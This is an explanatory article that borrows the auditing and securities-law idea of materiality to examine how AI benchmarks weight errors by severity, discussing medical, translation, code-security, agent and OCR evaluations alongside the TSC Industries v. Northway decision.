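# Materiality as a standard for deciding which AI errors matter

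## Accuracy, harm and the idea of materiality

Materiality is the standard that courts, accountants and auditors use to decide whether an error or omission is important to the people relying on the information. US judges use it when shareholders complain that a company misled them, and auditors use it when deciding whether to approve a company's accounts. People who test AI systems have a similar problem. Some of a system's mistakes change nothing and others can injure someone, but accuracy, the most familiar score for such systems, treats them all alike.

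### Accuracy and error rate

Accuracy is the share of test items that a system gets right. The definition in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), which concerns the detection of mistakes in medical text, is the usual one: correct labels divided by the size of the whole test set. The error rate is what remains:

error rate = wrong answers ÷ all answers = 1 − accuracy

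Two hypothetical systems each answer 100 medical questions and get 2 wrong. The first misspells a drug's name twice, writing "amoxicilin" for "amoxicillin", and a strict grader marks both answers wrong. The second spells everything correctly but twice gives a dose of 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. Both systems are 98% accurate. A pharmacist would still recognize the misspelled drug, but a tenfold dose of some drugs can kill. A hospital comparing only the scores would have no reason to choose one system over the other.

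A sensible test designer would probably stop marking the misspelling as wrong. But that is a judgement about which errors matter, and the designer still has to decide how to treat the errors in between, such as a dose 10% too high, a missing warning or an out-of-date brand name. Some evaluations go further and multiply each error by a severity weight, a number that reflects how bad it is.

In real tests, too, accuracy can be a poor guide to how much harm there is. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), the leading commercial models had an accuracy of 88.0%, but raters found some harm in 33.2% of their responses. Even if every inaccurate response was harmful, at least 21 in every 100 responses were both accurate and harmful. The more accurate groups of models did have lower harm rates. Open-source models had a lower accuracy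 (80.5%) and a higher harm rate (45.0%), and the faster, cheaper commercial models were in between on both measures.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured harm directly on 1,100 tasks drawn from doctors' real requests for advice from specialists. Depending on the model, the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, even though language models score close to the maximum on older tests of medical knowledge. Doing nothing would have carried that potential in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a needed test that the model never suggested. A test that checks only whether the stated answer is right can easily miss such omissions.

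### What the harm of an error depends on

The harm that an error does depends on the decision it feeds, the chance that someone catches it, and the cost if nobody does.

The decision comes first because the same words can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. A tenfold dose on a student's revision card may lose the student a mark, but the same mistake on a hospital order may reach a patient within the hour. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) describes two raters who disagreed about harm while marking medical answers in Hausa, a West African language. Some models had responded to emergencies with garbled or evasive text, which one rater called harmful and the other did not. The second rater had looked for harm in what the answers said, though they had hardly any content, while the first had considered the consequence for a person who needed urgent guidance and got none. The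 paper adopts the first rater's view as an explicit rule that garbled text counts as harm only when it replaces urgent instructions in an emergency.

The chance that someone catches an error depends on the users as well as the model, and high accuracy can lower it. Wu and colleagues note that users who find a system right nearly every time may accept its errors without checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Users also filter out good advice. In the same work, 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI help, and those with help often left out valuable recommendations from the AI. So the model's answer alone is not enough to judge the effect on a patient.

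A little arithmetic shows why the cost of an error isn't enough by itself. If someone relies on the answer,

expected harm = (1 − chance of a catch) × cost if nobody catches it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that pharmacists catch 95% of doses that are ten times too high, because they look absurd, and that each one they miss causes 100 units of harm. The expected harm per error is 0.05 × 100 = 5. A dose 50% too high looks ordinary. If pharmacists catch only 20% of those, and each one they miss causes 20 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.80 × 20 = 16. The smaller error is about three times as harmful on average. The catch rate depends on the pharmacy, so testing the model alone can't measure it.

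### Financial statements and misstatements

Accountants have long dealt with errors of unequal importance, in a setting where outsiders make decisions based on figures they cannot check. A company reports these figures in its financial statements. The *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, lists four. The balance sheet shows what the company owns and owes on a given date. The income statement shows what it earned and spent over a period, the cash flow statement shows the money that came in and went out, and the statement of shareholders' equity shows how the owners' stake changed. Footnotes explain the accounting choices behind the figures.

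A misstatement is a figure or disclosure in a company's financial statements that departs from the accounting rules, by mistake or on purpose. *AS 2810*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, gives a fuller definition that covers an item's amount, classification, presentation and disclosure. For example, a company misstates an amount if it records January's sales in December, and a classification if it lists a loan due in six months as long-term debt. Leaving out a required fact is also a misstatement.

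Some figures have no single right value, such as a company's estimate of how much of the money customers owe it will never be paid. For these estimates, the PCAOB has auditors work from a range of reasonable values. If the evidence supports any estimate from $4 million to $6 million and the company records $3 million, the misstatement is $1 million, the difference from the nearest reasonable figure. A figure inside the range is ordinarily not a misstatement, though an auditor should be suspicious if all the company's estimates lean in the same direction. Under a plain accuracy measure, any answer outside the acceptable range counts as one error, however far outside it is.

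### The audit and the auditor's opinion

In an audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's financial statements. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2017), economists describe the problem that audits address as information asymmetry: the company knows far more about its own affairs than investors do, and an independent opinion narrows the gap.

Auditors don't check everything. They examine evidence "on a test basis", in the words of the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, which sets out what their report must contain. They list the misstatements they find, except clearly trivial ones, and give the list to the company's management, which can correct them. Then they judge any that remain uncorrected.

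In a favourable formal opinion, the auditor states that the financial statements "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position, results and cash flows under the accounting rules. The auditor must also state in the report that management is responsible for the financial statements and the auditor for the opinion. The opinion is based on reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB's *AS 1000* describes as a high but not absolute level of assurance.

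When a material misstatement remains, the auditor gives either a qualified or an adverse opinion. A qualified opinion approves the statements with an exception. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* requires it to include a phrase such as "except for" and rules out "subject to" as too weak. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that the statements as a whole are not presented fairly. An auditor who cannot gather enough evidence may decline to give any opinion.

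Materiality lets an auditor give a favourable opinion on accounts that contain known errors, because the opinion says only that the accounts are fair "in all material respects". A large company records millions of transactions, and some of the entries will be wrong. If every error counted, the auditor would have to reject the accounts over a ten-cent mistake or certify them as free of error without having checked every entry. The drawback is that investors get the verdict without a list of the errors that the auditor let pass. Readers of an accuracy score, by contrast, learn how many errors there were but get no judgement about any of them.

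### Who sets the rules

The duty not to mislead investors comes from Congress. SEC chairman Atkins (2026) says in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* that the Securities Act of 1933 rests on the premise that markets work best when investors can base their decisions on honest information. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a company can face civil or criminal liability for misstating or omitting facts if those facts are material. Courts have had to work out what "material" means.

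Below Congress and the courts, several bodies with confusingly similar names write the rules. Some write the accounting rules that companies follow when they prepare their financial statements, and others write the auditing rules that auditors follow when they check those statements.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Writes and enforces disclosure rules for US public companies; oversees the PCAOB |
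| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Writes auditing rules for US public companies |
| Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) | Writes US accounting rules |
| International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) | Writes the accounting rules that many other countries use |
| International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) | Writes international auditing rules |
| American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) | Professional body; writes auditing rules for US private companies |

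The auditing rules overlap a good deal, partly because the PCAOB, which Congress created through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, started with rules that the AICPA had developed. The board adopted those rules on an interim basis in 2003 and didn't replace the group covering an auditor's general duties until it issued AS 1000 in 2024, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024).

The rules are still changing. In October, Hagy (2026) reported in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* that the PCAOB had revised its agenda for new standards after its first public comment period on the subject. At the SEC, Atkins wants to rebuild company disclosure around materiality, and in July praised a proposal that would let companies omit otherwise required items that are immaterial. Atkins quoted an old argument for this, Justice Thurgood Marshall's warning about burying shareholders in "an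 avalanche of trivial information", where a reader may miss the fact that counts.

### The working parts of materiality

Auditors meet materiality twice, first when they plan their tests, under the PCAOB's *AS 2105*, and again when they judge the errors they have found. Taken together with the law behind it, the standard has these parts:

1. **A link to a decision.** A fact is material if it would probably have changed the overall picture for a reasonable investor, the hypothetical careful reader whom the Supreme Court uses as its yardstick.
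2. **Probability and magnitude.** Some facts concern events that may never happen, so their importance depends on how likely the event is and how large it would be.
3. **A numerical threshold.** The auditor fixes an amount of money in advance, and a common starting point is 5% of pre-tax income.
4. **Qualitative factors.** Circumstances can make an error below the threshold material, for example when it hides a breach of law.
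5. **Rules for adding up.** Auditors judge errors together as well as singly, and they plan their tests around a lower amount, the tolerable misstatement, to leave room for errors that they fail to find.
6. **A protected group.** US securities law asks what matters to investors, and other reporting rules also take in workers, neighbours or the environment.

### Frequent, intentional and statistically significant errors

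An error can be frequent without being material. A billing program that loses a fraction of a cent on every invoice may err thousands of times a day without changing anyone's view of the company, while a single unrecorded loan might change it completely. Frequency still matters because small errors can add up to a material amount, which is why auditors total them.

Intent is also separate from materiality. In auditing, an unintentional misstatement is an error and an intentional one may be fraud, but either can be material or immaterial. Intent still counts as evidence. The PCAOB warns that a deliberate misstatement could be material even when the amount is small, and if senior managers are responsible, the auditor has to reconsider how far to trust everything else they have supplied.

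Statistical significance causes the most trouble in AI testing because the phrase sounds like importance. A difference between two systems is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and that depends heavily on the number of questions. If the invented system that gave two tenfold doses in 100 answers is compared with another that made no errors in 100, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.50. That is far above the customary cut-off of 0.05, even though two patients would have received ten times their dose. If two other systems answered 100,000 questions each, and one misspelled a drug name in 2.0% of its answers and the other in 1.8%, the difference would be statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.001, even though the misspellings would harm no patients.

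Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe harm among four clinical AI tools that look up medical sources before they answer. The tools may still differ in ways the study's cases could not detect. A hospital would be mistaken to treat the finding as proof that the tools are equally safe, and that mistake could be material.

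## How AI evaluations weight errors by severity

Evaluators can give each test item a severity weight so that dangerous errors count more than harmless ones. The score is then the share of the total weight that belongs to items the system got wrong, whereas an ordinary error rate is the share of items it got wrong. Researchers in medicine, translation, software security and other fields publish scores like this, but their weights differ widely and often have little justification.

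### The severity-weighted error rate

The formula is

severity-weighted error rate = total weight of the wrong answers ÷ total weight of all answers

or Σ wᵢeᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of item i and eᵢ is 1 if the system got it wrong and 0 if it got it right. With equal weights this is the plain error rate. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since multiplying every weight by ten leaves the result unchanged.

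Suppose two hypothetical systems answer five questions about a medicine:

| Question | Severity of an error | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it? | Mild | Wrong | Right |
| When did it go on sale? | Mild | Wrong | Right |
| Should patients take it with food? | Moderate | Wrong | Right |
| How long does it keep after opening? | Moderate | Right | Right |
| What is the maximum daily dose? | Severe | Right | Wrong |

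The plain error rates are 60% for System A and 20% for System B. Now give mild errors a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24. The five weights add up to 1 + 1 + 8 + 8 + 24 = 42. System A loses 1 + 1 + 8 = 10 of the 42, a rate of 24%, and System B loses 24, a rate of 57%. Other weights give other results:

| Weights (mild, moderate, severe) | System A | System B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
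| 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 20% | B |
| 1, 2, 3 | 44% | 33% | B |
| 1, 2, 4 | 40% | 40% | Tie |
| 1, 8, 24 | 24% | 57% | A |

Real tests use all three sets of unequal weights. System A ranks higher only if one severe error weighs more than two mild errors and one moderate error combined, and the systems' answers can't show whether it should.

A rearrangement of the formula shows when the weights matter at all:

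severity-weighted error rate = error rate × (average weight of the wrong items ÷ average weight of all items)

If a system's errors fall evenly across the mild and severe items, the fraction in brackets is close to 1 and the weights change almost nothing. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports a similar result from a test on construction rules. Questions about life safety had a weight of 3, questions about compliance 2 and general questions 1. Across 97 runs, the weighted error rate exceeded the plain one by an average of only 0.005, and in 87 of the 95 runs with full records the difference was within the margin of uncertainty. In relative terms, the weights changed the error rate by about 4%. They could not have changed it by more than about 17%, which implies that the average question had a weight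 of about 2.6 out of 3, so the weights had little room to affect the result.

All these calculations assign a weight to each question rather than to each error, so a system that states a maximum dose 5% too high loses as much as one that states a dose ten times too high. Distinguishing them requires someone to grade each error, which takes much more work.

### NOHARM

Wu and colleagues built NOHARM, a benchmark of medical advice, from 4,356 electronic requests that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. Physicians used these to prepare 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and altered details so that nobody could recognize the patients. Specialists then chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. The 100 cases and their 1,000 variants make up the benchmark's 1,100 tasks.

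Eight language models suggested good and bad ways to handle each case. After a physician had merged the duplicates, 4,249 possible actions remained, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9 for how far its benefits outweighed its harms:

| Rating | Judgement of the action | What counts as an error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Severe |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Moderate |
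| 3 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Mild |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Neither choice | None |
| 7 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Mild |
| 8 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Moderate |
| 9 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Severe |

Recommending a bad action is a harm of commission, and leaving out a good one is a harm of omission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it drops one level. An LLM grader, a language model that scores another system's output, then matches each answer to the list of rated actions.

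In one case, a patient with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and urgently referring the patient to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and other drugs to dampen the reaction. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

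The benchmark uses the ratings directly, without weights, to calculate the share of cases in which a model's advice could do severe harm. It uses weights in its main score, F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the weighted share of the model's recommendations that the physicians rated appropriate, so bad advice lowers it. Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the model covered, so omissions lower it. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

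The weights are 1 for a mild error, 8 for a moderate error and 24 for a severe error. Suppose a case has four appropriate actions, and omitting them would be one severe error, one moderate error and two mild errors. Their total weight is 24 + 8 + 1 + 1 = 34. A model that recommends everything except the most important action has a recall of 10 ÷ 34, or 29%. A model that recommends only the most important action has a recall of 71%. Without weights, the figures would be 75% and 25%.

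These weights imply that one severe error is as bad as three moderate ones or 24 mild ones. Wu and colleagues chose them by testing how stable the rankings of models were, not by measuring harm. They tried many combinations of weights and used Kendall's tau to compare each one's ranking with the rankings from neighbouring combinations. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. The researchers took the lowest weights for which tau reached 0.95. With 20 models, a tau of 0.95 would mean that two rankings order about five of the 190 pairs differently.

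Nobody could use a leaderboard that reshuffled at every small change in the weights, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. If a severe error really did 500 times as much harm as a mild one, a search for stable rankings would not reveal it. The method may also favour heavy weights automatically. If the weight combinations are evenly spaced, a step from 2 to 3 raises a weight by half, while a step from 24 to 25 raises it by 4%, and the smaller relative change will disturb the ranking less.

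In other checks, the models' ranking stayed nearly the same when Wu and colleagues penalized long answers or left out a whole category of action, such as counselling or referral. But the grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Since most of the severe errors were omissions, the rates of potential harm may be somewhat too high.

The physician trial also used the weighted score as its outcome. Each of the 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases, two with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The plans scored higher in the two conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't, though physicians with AI help still scored below the leading models working alone. If they had adopted every recommendation GPT-5.4 made to them, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model. No patient received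 care based on these plans, so the trial shows that AI help brought physicians closer to the specialists' ratings under one set of weights, but not whether it would have prevented injuries.

### ERRORQUAKE

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) described how a model's errors spread across a severity scale, which avoids having to decide how many mild errors equal a severe one. Wang put 10,000 questions from eight fields, including law, history and finance, to 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. LLM graders scored each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps, and three human experts scored a sample. A score of 0 means a correct answer, 1 a wrong detail in an essentially correct answer, 2 a wrong claim that a typical reader would rely on, 3 an answer built around a wrong central claim, and 4 a largely invented answer.

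The name comes from seismology. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, and the Gutenberg–Richter law describes how quickly the numbers fall:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

Here N(m) is the number of earthquakes, or errors, of severity m or more. The constant a sets the overall number, and b sets how quickly that number falls as severity rises. If b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. A low b is supposed to be a warning sign, because it means a larger share of the errors are severe.

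Models with similar accuracy often had different slopes (b). Using human consensus scores, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but slopes whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The count falls to 31 with the LLM graders' scores. Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both got 58.6% of the questions wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2's errors become about 4.5 times rarer with each additional point of severity (b = 0.655), and Ministral-14B's become about 13 times rarer (b = 1.122).

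Despite the difference in slopes, DeepSeek-V3.2 doesn't make more severe errors than Ministral-14B. Per million questions, Wang expects 4,261 errors of severity 3 or more from DeepSeek-V3.2 and 4,260 from Ministral-14B. At 2.5 or more, DeepSeek-V3.2 has clearly fewer, 11,028 against 18,291. The slopes and the error counts probably differ partly because Wang let the starting point of the fit vary from model to model. In the full results, the fit starts at severity 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and at 2.5 for Ministral-14B, so the two slopes describe different parts of the scale.

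A simpler comparison better supports the general claim that models with similar accuracy can differ in how often they make severe errors. Among the pairs of models with similar accuracy, 58 differed significantly in how often they made errors of severity 3 or more, even after a correction for the large number of comparisons. However, the slope is a poor guide to which model makes more severe errors.

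Wang set the criteria for several checks before running them, a practice called preregistration, and reported the failures along with the successes:

| Check | Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with similar accuracy but different slopes | At least 3 | 85 (31 with LLM graders) | Pass |
| Slopes stay stable on half of the data | Variation below 0.15 | 0.143 | Pass |
| Errors on easy questions predict the ranking of models by severe errors on hard ones | Correlation of at least 0.75 | 0.44 | Fail |
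| Predicted number of severe errors is within 1.5 times the real one | At least 65% of models | 19% | Fail |
| Ranking survives a correction for overly harsh grading | Correlation above 0.85 | 0.847 | Narrow fail |
| Ranking survives a coarser scale | Correlation above 0.85 | 0.43 with seven levels, 0.16 with five | Fail |

The most damaging failure occurs on a coarser scale. With five levels instead of the original nine, the new ranking of the models was almost unrelated to the old one. The ranking therefore depends on half-point distinctions, and in a pilot study the human rater could reliably tell apart only six of the nine levels. Other AI benchmarks mostly grade severity on three to five levels, so this kind of ranking would probably be meaningless for them.

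The relationship between model size and b is just as fragile. Among 14 models of the conventional "dense" design, larger models had lower values of b, with a correlation of −0.56, but the correlation became +0.84 when Wang started every fit at severity 1.5.

The scale also measures how false an answer is, not what a reader might do with it. An invented book scores 4, while an answer that gives a dose ten times too high would probably score 2.5 or 3, because its central claim is wrong but the rest is real. Wang found that fabrications made up 39% of the high-severity errors and none of the low-severity ones, but this is partly true by definition because the top two levels of the scale are only for fabrications.

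### Translation scores

Translation researchers were weighting errors well before language models became popular. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, which came out of the QTLaunchpad project, annotators mark each error in a translation, name its type and judge its severity. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reproduces instructions under which an error is minor if the style, grammar or word choice could be better, and major if it seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read.

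No standard set of weights has emerged. *Human Evaluation of English–Irish Transformer-Based NMT* (2024) used MQM's recommended defaults of 1 for a minor error and 10 for a major one. *MQM-APE* (2024) followed a 2021 scheme with weights of 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for critical errors, and *LQM* (2026) uses the same weights. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) adopts a Japanese guideline that sets the three weights at 1, 10 and 100 and defines critical errors as those that make a translation unusable and may damage someone's health, finances or reputation.

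*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of weights and kept 1, 5 and 10 because they gave the most stable ranking, much the same reasoning as in NOHARM. But this set had a correlation of only 0.27 on the stability test, and the other three had correlations of about 0.05.

One critical error can count as much as 10, 25 or 100 minor ones, depending on the scheme. Schemes also differ in how they turn the weights into a score. In LQM, the score is 100 × (1 − total weight ÷ number of words), with a minimum of 0. One critical error in a 100-word translation lowers the score to 75, as do 25 minor errors. In MQM-APE, the score for a passage cannot fall below −25. A single critical error brings it to that minimum, so further critical errors in the same passage do not lower the score.

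### Insecure code, agents and scanned text

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, test whether language models write secure code, with 98 cases based on real flaws in the software of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Security engineers rated each flaw as medium, high or critical under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard. A critical flaw is one that could let an attacker run programs on the machine or take it over completely. The weights are 1, 2 and 4, and the score is the weighted share of successes:

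score = Σ (success rate on case i × weight of case i) ÷ Σ weights

The score is 1 minus the severity-weighted error rate. The 34 critical cases are about a third of the test but account for 136 of the 249 points, or 55%. Chen and colleagues also publish a score with all weights equal, so readers can see how much the weighting changes the result. However, a case's weight does not depend on how the program fails. On a critical case, a program that does not work at all loses the same 4 points as one that works but lets an attacker in, although the company would quickly notice the broken program and might never notice the insecure one.

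For AI agents, which take actions such as issuing refunds, the errors themselves can be graded. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had an LLM grader look for broken rules, such as charging the wrong amount or changing an account without authorization. A violation of low severity has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, and only the worst violation in each task counts. The safety score is

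safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity in those tasks)

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and commits a low-severity violation in seven of them. Its safety score is 1 − 0.07 × 0.25 = 0.9825. Another agent attempts the same number of tasks and commits low-severity violations in three and a high-severity violation in a fourth. Its average severity is (3 × 0.25 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.4375, so its score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.4375, also 0.9825. A company would hardly consider the two agents equally safe if the high-severity violation had exposed customers' personal data.

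Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint instead, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a good average. That seems right, but severity weights alone don't set the limit that a hard constraint needs.

Severity can also help people decide which errors to look at first. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, studied software that turns images of text into editable text. The standard measure is the character error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra characters divided by the length of the correct text. They kept this formula, but instead of counting each error as 1, they had an LLM grader give it a severity between 0 and 1 based on how hard it would be for a reader to notice and repair. Most readers can repair "strategicallv" at once,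 but they have no way of knowing that anything is wrong if the software turns the agency acronym AGFD into ACFD. In one 35-character line, six errors gave a character error rate of 0.171, but their severities added up to only 1.90, for a weighted rate of 0.054.

When Nguyen and Zang sorted the errors by severity, the top 10% of the list contained 81% to 92% of the damage that readers would have caught by checking the errors they considered worst. When the two rates ranked a pair of transcriptions in opposite order, English readers agreed with the weighted rate 71% of the time. But for scoring a whole transcription, the weighted rate was no better than a simple count that ignored spacing, punctuation and capital letters and treated all other errors equally. The correlation with English readers' ratings was 0.89 for the weighted rate and 0.93 for the simple count.

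### Expected cost

The schemes so far begin with an error and ask how bad it looks. Expected-cost scoring begins with a decision. The evaluator lists the ways the decision can turn out, puts a cost on each and adds up:

expected cost = Σ (share of cases with an outcome × cost of that outcome)

*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends that evaluations of any system that sorts cases into categories assign each kind of decision a penalty that fits the use. The plain error rate is the special case in which every wrong decision has a penalty of 1 and every right one has a penalty of 0.

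For example, two hypothetical screening tests each examine 1,000 people for cancer. Test X misses 2 cancers and raises 50 false alarms, while Test Y misses 1 cancer and raises 120 false alarms. Test X makes fewer errors, 52 against 121. But if a missed cancer counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, the weighted total is 250 for Test X and 220 for Test Y, so Test Y is better. Test X is better if the ratio is below 70. The weights determine which test is better, as they did with the five questions about a medicine, but here the weight represents how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, which a doctor or a patient can dispute.

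Few researchers weight errors by severity. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) reviewed papers from three 2024 conferences. At ICML and FAccT, accuracy was the most common measure, used in more than half of the papers.

The hard part of weighting errors by severity is determining what they cost. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define a price of error, the amount that an organization would pay to avoid one mistake by the model. They add this to the cost of running the model and of waiting for the answer, and the best model is the one with the lowest total cost, so the choice depends on the price of error. On difficult mathematics problems, slower "reasoning" models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than $0.01, if waiting was free. If waiting cost $10 a minute, a mistake had to cost more than $10.

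Zellinger and Thomson estimate the price of a medical diagnostic error from malpractice suits. They take the average payout to be $500,000, and their figures imply that about one error in 1,500 leads to a suit, which gives about $333 per error. They also quote an estimate of about $1,000. Both numbers have a traceable source, unlike the 1:8:24 ratio. But they measure only the cost to the doctor or hospital, so they leave out injuries to patients who never sue. Using a single price for all diagnostic errors can help a hospital choose a model, but it treats a missed cancer the same as a missed cold.

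Many tasks have no payouts or other records on which to base the weights. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) argues that approximate weights are still better than treating all errors as equal, and suggests using disagreement among annotators to set them. If ten people split six to four over whether a comment is toxic, either answer is defensible, so an error should count for little. If all ten agree, a wrong answer is a clear failure. This sensibly avoids punishing a system on borderline cases, but it measures how clear an error is rather than how much it matters, since ten people can agree about something that makes no difference to anyone.

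An evaluator who can't settle on one cost for an error can report results for a range of costs. *DATUM* (2026), which describes a system for spatial reasoning with language models, varies the cost of an error that the system misses from 1 to 200 times the cost of having a person review an item. Reviewing every item by hand has a fixed cost of 1 per item, so an automatic method is worth using as long as its expected cost per item stays below 1. *DATUM* reports that its own system stayed below 1 up to a higher error cost than any automatic rival, and that rivals beat it only where errors cost almost nothing. Readers can look up the result for whatever cost they think is right, such as 30 reviews per missed error.

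### What the weights leave open

Under a materiality standard, evaluators would have to justify weighting one error more heavily than another. Expected-cost scoring can provide that justification when the evaluator knows which decision the output will inform. Most other weights are round numbers assigned to labels like "major" and "critical". Testing whether rankings are stable cannot justify these weights, because the test uses only the scores.

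A materiality standard would have to separate errors that matter from errors that don't. In a weighted sum, every error counts a little, so enough small ones outweigh a large one. Under NOHARM's weights, 25 mild errors are worse than a severe one. Translation researchers come closest to making this distinction. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) grades errors on four levels and treats the upper two as major. Before scoring, it discards consistency errors at the lowest level but keeps fluency and accuracy errors at that level.

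*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) covers translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. A translation needed 87 points out of 100 to pass and 95 for a high pass. Under a stricter rule, any critical error meant failure, whatever the score. Six translations that had passed on points failed under this rule.

Pass marks like these also come closest to a rule for how much total error is acceptable, and most of the other schemes have none. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* makes pass marks optional and refers evaluators to outside guidelines for suitable values. Without a pass mark, a hospital can tell that a severity-weighted error rate of 24% is better than one of 57%, but not whether 24% is good enough to use.

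## The legal test of whether an error bears on a decision

Judges in US securities cases, like evaluators who use expected-cost scoring, start from a decision. The judges ask whether the error would have counted in the decision-maker's thinking. Their test comes from a dispute over a shareholder vote in 1969. Accountants and auditors have adopted versions of it, and judges in other fields of law use weaker or stronger tests.

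### The vote at TSC Industries

The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In February 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries' voting shares from TSC's founder and his family. Five National nominees joined TSC's ten-member board, and National's president became the board's chairman. That October the board approved a plan to sell all of TSC's assets to National. TSC's shareholders would exchange their shares for National preferred stock and warrants (rights to buy ordinary shares at a fixed price). The two companies sent shareholders a joint proxy statement, a document that explains a proposal and asks for their votes, and the deal went through.

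Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued under an SEC rule against proxy statements that are false or misleading about a material fact. It complained that the statement left out several things:

- National's president chaired TSC's board, and National's executive vice president chaired TSC's executive committee.
- Both companies had told the SEC that National "may be deemed" TSC's parent.
- The investment bank that called the terms fair had valued the warrants at about $3.50 each, although they were trading at $5.25.
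- National and a mutual fund with ties to it had made 8.5% of the reported trades in National's ordinary shares, which might have propped up the price.

The omission about the warrants looks the most serious. In early November a TSC ordinary share traded at $13.25, and the securities offered for it were worth $16.19 at market prices, a premium of $2.94, or 22%. If the warrants are valued at $3.50, the premium shrinks to $0.31, or 2%. The companies replied that news of the deal had already pushed up TSC's share price by November, and that at early October prices the premium was 14% even with the lower value for the warrants.

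The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case, defined material facts as "all facts which a reasonable shareholder might consider important". On that basis, it ruled without a trial that the omissions were material. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling, with eight justices taking part.

### Why "might" became "would"

Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote the opinion, thought "might" was too low a standard because it covers even very unlikely possibilities. A company can owe a lot of money for a misleading proxy statement. If it could be liable for leaving out any fact that might interest someone, its managers would protect themselves by disclosing everything, which is why Marshall warned of an avalanche of trivia.

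The Supreme Court therefore held that an omitted fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder "would consider it important" when choosing how to vote. Marshall also described the test as requiring a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen the fact as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information.

The two chairmanships did not settle the case because of the total mix of information shareholders already had. The proxy statement disclosed that National owned 34% of TSC, that nobody else owned more than 10%, and that five of the ten directors were National's nominees, including its president and executive vice president. Anyone who read this knew that National had influence over TSC, so the two job titles added little. But Marshall noted that if the statement had left out the 34% stake and the five nominees,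 the omission would plainly have been material, whether or not National controlled TSC.

The importance of a fact depends on what else the reader could see. A severity weight fixed in advance can't reflect this, because the penalty for a missing warning is the same whether the rest of the answer makes the danger obvious or hides it.

Despite the worry about trivia, Marshall wrote that doubts about a fact's importance should be resolved in favour of the shareholders. Ideally, a court would work out whether they would have approved the deal if they had known all the facts, but nobody can know that with certainty. The rule is meant to prevent misleading statements as well as to compensate for them, and management writes the statement, so it can remove the doubt by disclosing the fact. An evaluator who adopted the same principle would treat an error of uncertain importance as material when the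 system's maker could have prevented it more easily than the user could have discovered it.

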